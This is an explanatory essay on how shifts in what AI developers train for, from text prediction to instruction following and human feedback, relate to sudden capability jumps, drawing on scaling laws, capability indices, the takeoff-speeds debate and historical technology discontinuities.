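# Changes in What AI Developers Train For, and Sudden Jumps in Capability

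## Training targets, scaling trends and what counts as a jump

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Since 2018, developers have changed what they train these models to do several times. Early models learned only to predict text. Developers then trained models to follow instructions, hold a conversation, use tools such as web browsers, and solve problems whose answers a computer can check. Over the same years, the models also grew larger and were trained with more data and computing power, which would have improved them anyway. Judging how much a new kind of training added therefore requires a trend to compare the new models with and a scale for measuring the difference.

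### Pretraining, post-training and training targets

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage has a training target, which is what that stage rewards. The first stage, and usually the largest, is pretraining. The model processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody needs to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. The resulting model is called a base model.

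A base model can do more than its training target suggests, because many tasks can be written as text to continue. For example, the most likely continuation of a film review followed by the word "Sentiment:" is a verdict on the film. Wei and Tay (2022) note in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that this often lets language models perform tasks they never saw in training. But a base model is awkward to use, because it may respond to a plain question with more questions, as on an exam paper, instead of an answer.

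Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Some of it still trains the model to predict text, but the text consists of good responses to requests that developers have collected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response and receives a reward, for instance when a human rater prefers it. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer or whether software passes a test. A change of target occurs when a developer puts substantial training effort into a new target of this sort. The older stages usually remain, and a model that reasons through checkable problems still began by predicting text.

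### The scaling law for prediction error

Pretraining is the part of this process that researchers can forecast best. They measure a model's error (its "loss") by taking the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averaging the negative logarithm of those probabilities. Lower is better. The standard formula for how this error falls as models grow comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters:

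L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the predicted error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from the limited amount of training text. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

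The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the data points from one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone shifted the data term by about 13%. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

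We can use these values to compare two real models that used about the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted error is 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321, or about 2.00. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted error is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.97. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Ten times Chinchilla's computation, split evenly between size and data, would reduce the error to about 1.92. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token would then rise from 13.9% to 14.6%, compared with 16.2% for an ideal predictor.

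These changes in error are small, and their practical importance can't be calculated from the formula, which predicts error on text rather than success at a task. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which Hoffmann and colleagues report as an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. The formula could not have predicted that improvement from a 0.03 difference in error. It also has no term for post-training, tools, or inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

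The 2022 scaling law has limits even when used for its intended purpose. Earlier work from 2020 had recommended that, for ten times the computing budget, developers increase model size 5.5 times and training text only 1.8 times, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the 2022 formula and found that its predictions got worse as the gap widened between the runs used for fitting and the larger runs to be predicted. A ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises error for a fixed training budget, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers deliberately train small models for far longer because they cost less to run.

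### Latent ability and deployed capability

A base model may answer a question phrased one way and ramble when it is phrased another way, so what a model could do can differ from what people get from it. Latent ability is what a model does not do by default but can do with better prompting or a little further training. Deployed capability is what users can do with a released system, including its interface and tools.

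A change of training target can greatly raise a model's deployed capability while barely changing its latent ability. Suppose a base model can draft a decent contract, but only when the prompt imitates a legal textbook. A modest amount of training on instructions could get the model to draft one on request. Users would see a leap, although the model had gained most of the underlying ability gradually during pretraining. If the new training instead taught the model something that no prompt could have drawn out before, the leap would have a different explanation and would imply a different forecast for the next change of target.

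Test scores fall between the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) caution in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the amount of inference compute and the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns), and that testers' choices often differ from the setup of a released product. Scores also omit price and speed, so a cheap, fast assistant can change what people do with AI without changing benchmark scores.

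### Level jumps, slope changes and years of progress

A rise above an earlier trend can take two forms. In a level jump, capability moves up once and then continues at the old rate, on a higher line. In a slope change, the rate of progress itself changes and stays changed. The size of a jump in years of progress is the distance above the old trend line divided by the old yearly rate:

years of progress = (observed score − score expected from the earlier trend) / earlier yearly gain

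On an invented index, the best model's score is 100 and rises by 10 points a year, so on trend it would reach 120 after two years. Developers now adopt a new training target. The table shows the index under four assumptions: the new training changes nothing, adds 8 points once, raises the yearly gain from 10 to 15, or both adds the 8 points and raises the yearly gain.

| | No change | Level jump | Slope change | Both |
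|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 120 | 128 | 120 | 128 |
| Year 3 | 130 | 138 | 135 | 143 |
| Year 4 | 140 | 148 | 150 | 158 |
| Lead over old trend in year 4 | 0 | 0.8 years | 1.0 year | 1.8 years |

The level jump gives a constant lead of 0.8 years of progress. The slope change gives no lead at first, but adds half a year of lead each year. By year 4 the two are only two points apart, so it would be hard to tell them apart from that year alone. Doing so takes several measurements after the change and a well-measured trend before it.

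The same arithmetic works for quantities that grow by doubling, with gaps measured in doublings. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies it to the gap between the task lengths an AI agent can manage 50% and 80% of the time. That gap is two doublings, or 14 months of progress at seven months per doubling.

How many months of progress a jump represents depends on the earlier rate, which is itself an estimate. Ho and colleagues put progress among leading models at 0.55 units a year on their own scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At those rates, a jump of half a unit would equal nine to thirteen months of progress. To find out how soon an acceleration would become visible, they simulated benchmark scores for a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, fitted two straight lines that meet at an unknown date, and compared the slopes. With moderate noise,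 the method detected the acceleration within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. A break in a fitted line is therefore a reason to look for other evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which dates an acceleration to around 2024, for example, draws on four measures of capability.

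### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark measures long trends poorly. Very weak models all score near zero, very strong ones all score near 100%, and on most benchmarks, scores rise from one extreme to the other within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index). If older and intermediate models have taken one test, and intermediate and newer models have taken another, the intermediate models' scores on both tests make it possible to place all the models on one scale.

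The index rests on a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it in this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a single capability score, its ECI. Each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty, which is on the same scale as ECI. A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 would go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The same gain in capability would therefore look much larger to someone who tracked only ARC-AGI than to someone who tracked only WeirdML.

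Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The units are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences are meaningful, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that equal differences should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It also warns that a model's number may shift slightly when new results arrive, because every update refits the whole set.

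Because the index is an average, it hides differences between skills, such as when a model does well at coding and badly at tasks involving images. The choice of benchmarks matters more when developers change what they train for. Ho and colleagues concede that the benchmarks in their original version probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, which are also the subjects where automatic checks are easiest to build. If a new training target mainly improves work that can be checked automatically, an index with that leaning will show a larger jump than people who use the models for other work will notice.

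### The time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a scale with more familiar units. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from picking out a script file by its name (3 seconds) to speeding up a financial program with custom graphics-chip code (8 hours) and beyond. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. For a minority of tasks they relied on estimates. They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve:

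probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h divided by t. A system with a 60-minute horizon then has even odds on a one-hour task, odds of four to one (80%) on a 15-minute task and odds of one to four (20%) on a four-hour task. These figures are close to those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of early 2025, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

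A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. A system's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a codebase as the people who maintained it. Such a factor scales every horizon equally, so it doesn't change the number of doublings between two models, which is what matters for measuring jumps.

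The scale has other weak points. METR tests each model with a scaffold that it selects and adjusts before the main test, so a better scaffold can raise the result. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges a slight change in what the method estimates. Even the larger set has few very long tasks, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

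Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same gain in ability. The logistic curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their model was better at predicting success on tasks not used to fit it. The relationship they found is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task in METR's collection is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even so, METR's straight-line horizons nearly match the new model's general ability scores after rescaling, so the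 familiar chart may be a better record of ability than of task length.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued in 2022 and 2023 about whether jumps were real changes in the models or results of how they were measured. That argument was about scale, with the training target held constant. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance through several increases in model size and then rose sharply. They also noted that error in predicting text had followed a predictable trend over more than seven orders of magnitude.

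*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a different explanation, arguing that the sharp rise can appear or disappear with the choice of metric, even for the same outputs from the same models. An invented example shows how. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right independently with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. The chance of a correct answer is then p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%, so steady improvement in accuracy per token looks like a sudden jump. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a success rate of 0.1% will usually show up as zero on 200 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers to addition problems, the improvement became gradual and, they said, predictable.

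This explained many of the examples, though not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. They measured accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the right option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The last two metrics are continuous, so on the mirage account they should have shown no threshold, but performance on all three began to improve only once pretraining error had dropped below a certain level. They proposed defining an emergent ability by that level of error instead of by model size.

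The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the question as open and criticises the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps in their review of published benchmarks. Four successive models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have met that threshold, which is hard to defend. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, where the jump persists under continuous metrics.

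*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a metric's mathematical form matters, but that the metric must also correspond to mastery of the task. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is useless to an accountant, for example. The all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of deployed capability, and the jump it records is real to the user. For forecasting, accuracy per token is more useful because it was already rising while the all-or-nothing score was still zero.

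## 2018–2021: The argument from evolution

A debate about human evolution predates the dispute over emergent abilities and is more directly relevant to what happens when a training target changes. Its participants wanted to forecast AI "takeoff", the transition to systems far more capable than humans. They disagreed about whether capability would rise gradually or jump during that transition.

### Humans and chimpanzees

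*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the contrast between humans and chimpanzees as the usual evidence for expecting discontinuous progress in AI. The two lineages split only a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. Yet humans developed language, art and science and came to dominate the planet, while chimpanzees did not. If tripling the size of a brain and slightly adjusting its design was enough to get from apes to space travel, then a larger neural network with a slightly better design might also go from unimpressive to world-changing, with little warning from earlier models.

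### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered this the best argument for a sudden takeoff and answered it in a 2018 essay, Takeoff Speeds. He expected a "slow" takeoff, which he defined as world economic output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is slow only compared with what his opponents expected.

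His general reason was that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one, and the worse version is worth having. Chimpanzees look like an exception because they biologically resemble a slightly worse version of humans but affect the world far less than slightly worse humans would.

Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Those abilities overlap somewhat with the ones a chimpanzee needs, or humans would never have evolved. But natural selection was not acting on them directly, so simple changes that would have improved them enormously could go unused for millions of years.

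Christiano gave two reasons why natural selection did little to develop abilities that eventually let one species take over the world. Selection has no foresight, so it can't favour a trait because distant descendants will benefit. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing on what they know, even when their group gains a great deal. But as animals and their surroundings change, a skill that used to make no difference can become an advantage. Selection then starts to act on it, and the easy improvements come quickly.

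He concluded from this that, in general, the quantity under selection improves gradually, while other quantities can change very fast. He thought the same was true of human technology, where features that nobody is working on change abruptly all the time. Because AI developers will be working on usefulness, he expected it to rise smoothly. An AI at the "chimpanzee stage" would be far more useful than a chimpanzee, because its developers would have built it to be useful.

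The reply depends on AI developers not starting to select for something new, as evolution did. Christiano wrote that evolution could easily go from ignoring a trait to favouring it, but that "nothing analogous will happen for AI projects". Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes the passage at length. Christiano added that such shifts often happen within a single training run, though not across the whole field.

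### What the argument implies for a change of target

Christiano used his rule to predict smooth progress, but it also predicts jumps. If developers begin to train for something they had neglected, measures of it may rise abruptly, for the same reason that human culture developed abruptly.

Suppose a model's usefulness is its knowledge, measured as the share of questions it can answer correctly, multiplied by the share of its answers in a form people can use. Developers first train only for knowledge, which grows by 10% a year while the usable share stays at 20%. They then train for usable answers, and that share rises to 80%. Usefulness quadruples, which would have taken more than 14 years at the old rate, but a test of knowledge alone would show no change.

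This example produces a level jump. Afterwards the usable share can rise only from 80% to 100%, so progress soon falls back to the rate at which knowledge grows. A target with no nearby limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, could keep adding to the yearly gain and produce a slope change instead.

A defender of Christiano could answer that developers wanted usefulness all along, and that predicting text was only a means to it. Developers who watch usefulness closely should notice the neglected factor early, while the models are still weak and quadrupling their usefulness matters little. If so, scores on individual benchmarks may jump while overall usefulness rises smoothly. The size of the jump people see then depends on how long developers leave a profitable target unused, and on how much relevant ability the models gain in the meantime.

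### Ngo's critique and Shah's replies

Ngo, another AI safety researcher, gave the reply its usual name, the "changing selection pressures argument" (Issawiki, *Changing selection pressures argument*). He broke it into two claims. He gave roughly 50% to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple yet powerful change to their AI systems.

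Ngo's first figure reflects his uncertainty about why other animals have so little culture. He thought chimpanzees had fairly good general cognitive and social skills but lacked skills such as language and teaching. He gave 45% to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour such skills. Speaking is useless without a listener, and a listener risks being deceived. But Ngo pointed out that altruistic behaviour faces similar obstacles and still evolved in many animals, perhaps starting among relatives.

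Ngo gave 40% to the possibility that culture is not very useful until an animal's other abilities are close to human. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of copying lasts ten attempts on average before one fails. Raising the success rate to 95% doubles that to twenty, so a small improvement in accuracy can let knowledge build up much faster. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve in animals without strong general abilities. He took both possibilities as support for sudden progress in AI. If either is right, the jump comes from the abilities themselves, and it would still happen if developers trained directly for usefulness.

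Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points to another feature of the human case, the passing of knowledge between generations. In other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information forward. A species that begins to pass on knowledge gains a second, much faster way to accumulate ability. AI models trained on human writing start with this accumulated knowledge, so this part of the human leap may have no counterpart in AI.

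Ngo based the lower figure, for the claim about developers, partly on past oversights. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*, and other sciences have had oversights as large. An oversight may also have larger effects as computing power grows. If ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power keeps progress smooth even when ideas arrive irregularly. If ideas instead make better use of computing power, an idea that arrives late produces a bigger jump, because more computing power is available by then. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved from the first situation to the second.

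His other reason was what he called "capabilities misspecification". Developers may know what they want but be unable to specify it to the training procedure. They may instead train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as he thought had happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's large text predictor of 2020. The AI would then be trained for something other than what its developers wanted, much as evolution selected chimpanzees for things other than the ability to develop technology.

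Ngo's figures imply a 15% chance that Christiano's reply holds, if it needs both claims and they are independent. But Ngo himself reported only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the discussion had by then narrowed to a small part of the evidence. He later said that the two questions were hard to separate.

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, objected to both questions in the comments. He wrote that simple changes to chimpanzees obviously existed, since humans evolved, and that what mattered was whether AI developers would overlook the equivalent changes. He thought Ngo was wrong to look for the answer in how good humans are at optimising, because Christiano's argument was about what they optimise for. Shah would expect continuous progress even from developers who were as bad at optimising as evolution, provided they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

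Shah illustrated this with a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late, in order to understand general relativity, and learns it unusually fast because of the mathematics already learned in physics. A chart of the student's algebra skill would show a sudden jump, while a chart of physics skill would show nothing unusual. He thought it would be misleading to call the late start an oversight, because the student had not been trying to learn algebra until then.

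Ngo answered with a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much more continuous than humans' had been. Ngo leaned slightly towards disagreeing. He also expected AI researchers to spend long periods looking in the wrong direction while unused potential built up. Shah replied that better understanding could just as well make progress less continuous, because it lets people find more fundamental insights, as seemed to have happened with nuclear weapons.

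On AI, Shah and Ngo can both be partly right, because usefulness and the training target influence a model at different stages. During training, only the target counts, and GPT-3's was predicting text. Developers and their customers then judge the finished model by whether it is useful, which affects what gets built next. That feedback keeps usefulness from being neglected forever, as Shah's argument requires, but it works more slowly than training and depends on somebody noticing what the target leaves out. Ngo's point about misspecification therefore weakens Christiano's premise more than his history of oversights does, since developers can want the same thing for years and still abruptly change what they train for.

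### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher who expected a far more sudden takeoff, went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated it with him. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript.

Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not been selecting for science, but thought this missed what was remarkable about humans. Brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be able to build nuclear power plants. Natural selection also works by adding relatively few genes to animals that already function. He therefore argued that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design can produce ability across a huge range of new subjects. Such a change was possible whatever evolution was selecting for, so AI developers might find one too.

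He also thought that Christiano was arguing from ignorance. In his view, the differences between AI development and evolution explain why the human leap might not recur, but they give no positive reason to expect smooth progress. A system with 95% of the technology of a later one might have less than 10% of its effect. In a nuclear pile, for example, a chain reaction dies out if the neutron multiplication factor is 0.999 and grows if it is 1.001. He said that AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, contained only a small amount of innovation compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go performance.

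Yudkowsky conceded that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when people select for general ability on purpose. He also accepted that GPT-3 could handle a wider range of text problems than a chimpanzee while being shallower.

Christiano replied that things are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them. He thought AlphaGo's jump came from Go research moving from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress. By the time AI had a transformative effect, he expected, hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars would have gone into it, so nobody would find such easy gains. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

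This makes his rule easier to apply to a change of target. A well-funded field can have spent almost nothing on a particular kind of training. Spending on it could then rise a hundredfold while the total budget barely changes, which is close to the situation Christiano described for Go. The largest jumps should come when a developer first puts serious effort into a target, and later rounds should yield less per dollar.

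The debate also showed how hard it was to test either view. Christiano proposed Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, as a test case. He expected its value to reach something under $10 million a year fairly quickly and then perhaps double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Christiano objected that someone who claims events proved him right must say something in advance about what he expects. That is a fair complaint about the forecast, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about evolution. The human case is good evidence that small changes in design can sometimes bring very large gains, but it provides very little evidence about when AI developers will find such a change, or whether weaker systems will already have made most of the money by then.

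### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Both sides appealed to the history of technology, which the research group AI Impacts had been studying systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress it represented at the previous rate. They recorded jumps of at least ten years, called those of at least a hundred years "large", and called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

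The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events and occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general should be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately examined 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12, and estimated that about four would turn out to be large and robust on closer study.

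Nuclear weapons were one of the clearest cases. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives had gone from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of the same weight of TNT over roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times, eleven more doublings, or over 5,000 years of progress at this rounded rate. AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000 years. The weapons relied on a newly discovered source of energy and a reaction that needs a critical mass, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. But the Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase in spending on explosives research, which fits Christiano's. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of a given explosive effect.

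The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put crossing speed 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years, but they hadn't been able to fly far enough to make the crossing. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, years of gradual gains in speed caused a sudden jump in how fast the Atlantic could be crossed. Similarly, a change in what developers train an AI for could make a latent ability appear suddenly.

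AI Impacts also sorted its trends by how close each measure was to the purpose of the work. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, is desirable but not the main purpose. A performance measure, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, roughly captures that purpose.

| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years per trend | Jumps of 100+ years per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
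| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

This fits Christiano's rule, since jumps were far more common in measures that people were not mainly trying to improve. For example, the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells to an altitude of 42,300 metres, 227 years ahead of the trend, but the Germans had built it to hit Paris from 75 miles away and frighten the population. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building.

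The table is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It includes jumps that the researchers did not consider robust, and only six of the trends measure the performance of a product. Overlapping trends in the size of Royal Navy ships and the height of structures account for at least 37 of the 73 jumps in product features. The ship trends have no jumps if one assumes they followed an accelerating curve. People don't always neglect features, either. The builders of the Eiffel Tower wanted height, and physicists had been finding warmer superconductors for decades when the record jumped by 140 years' worth of progress in 1987. Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into them, and Christiano's rule depends on the answer.

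The study found no jump of ten years or more in either of its AI trends, which were the strength of chess programs and accuracy at labelling images. The image trend included AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. But ten years is a very high threshold for AI. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000. A jump of two or three years would transform what people could do with AI and wouldn't appear in the study's counts. Grace does mention that AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short trend, and that chess programs were once four years ahead of theirs.

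The study's results on rates of progress may be more useful for AI than its count of jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a jump should also expect the rate of progress to change. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) suggests this may happen because the first version of a new technology is usually poor and leaves many easy improvements to make. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks, but a cable laid eight years later was far faster. Telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth times distance, doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards.

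Korzekwa's main counterexample is computer hardware, where progress stayed very smooth through several changes in the underlying technology. Christiano's rule would predict this for a measure that a whole industry was already working to improve.

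## 2021–2022: From predicting text to following instructions

GPT-3's customers soon ran into the misspecification problem that Ngo had described. OpenAI had trained the model to predict text, but customers wanted it to do what they asked. OpenAI responded with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human demonstrations and ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, and Christiano was one of the paper's primary authors.

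One of OpenAI's sample prompts defines "serendipity" and then asks for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 responded with three more definitions, each followed by the same request. InstructGPT restated the definition and wrote a sentence about a woman called Lori, who moves to a new city and finds the perfect job by chance.

GPT-3's response is a reasonable prediction, because on a web page one vocabulary exercise often follows another. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers chose these prompts to show the contrast, but they didn't choose among the responses. A third prompt asked what a list was for in a short piece of code. The paper shows GPT-3 responding with multiple-choice options, but notes that it answered the question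 about half the time. GPT-3 therefore already had some of the ability, but users couldn't rely on it.

### Supervised instruction tuning

The simplest remedy is to continue next-token training on requests paired with good responses. Developers usually compute the error only on the tokens of the response.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tried this with a model called FLAN, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They started with a base model of 137 billion parameters and 62 public datasets, covering tasks such as translation, summarisation and judging the sentiment of reviews. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrased the task as an instruction. They sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task and tested the model only on types left out of its tuning. To test translation, for example, they tuned a separate copy of the model on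 everything except translation. Tuning took 30,000 steps, less than 2% of the number in pretraining, and covered about 250 million tokens, compared with 2.49 trillion in the pretraining collection.

A test is "zero-shot" if the prompt contains no worked examples and "few-shot" if it contains some. With the best template for each task, zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was larger. The comparison with FLAN's own base model, which uses FLAN's average scores across templates, is better evidence of where the gain came from.

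| Task | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation (BLEU score) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Whether one statement follows from another (ANLI, first round) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first three tasks, FLAN's zero-shot scores rose enormously, but only to within a point of what the base model had already reached with a few examples in its prompt, so anyone who had run that few-shot test could have forecast them. On ANLI, examples didn't improve the base model's score, yet FLAN still gained eight points. Either tuning taught the model something, or examples were a poor way to bring out what it could do. Results varied even among similar tasks. On SNLI, which also tests whether one statement follows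 from another, FLAN scored 43.0, well below the base model's few-shot 54.7.

Tuning did not help when the task already looked like pretraining. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, FLAN scored 56.4, compared with 57.0 before tuning. Wei and colleagues argue that an instruction adds nothing when the task is simply to continue the text. On four other kinds of task, the average score was 55.2 after tuning with instructions and 37.3 after tuning on the same data without them.

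Tuning improved performance on unseen tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse in models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the tuning tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity. A developer who had tried this method on the models of a few years earlier might have concluded that it didn't work. This supports Ngo's point that ideas which arrive late can produce bigger jumps. In 2022 Chung and colleagues at Google applied the same approach to a larger model, PaLM, and called the result Flan-PaLM.

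### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

FLAN's datasets consisted mostly of tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues found that these two tasks made up only about 18% of prompts from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When they tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and compared it with InstructGPT on customers' prompts, raters preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time.

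People can judge whether a short story is good, which no automatic check can do, and they can usually judge a response faster than they can write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these judgements into a reward. Researchers had first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summarising text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and applied RLHF to GPT-3 in three steps.

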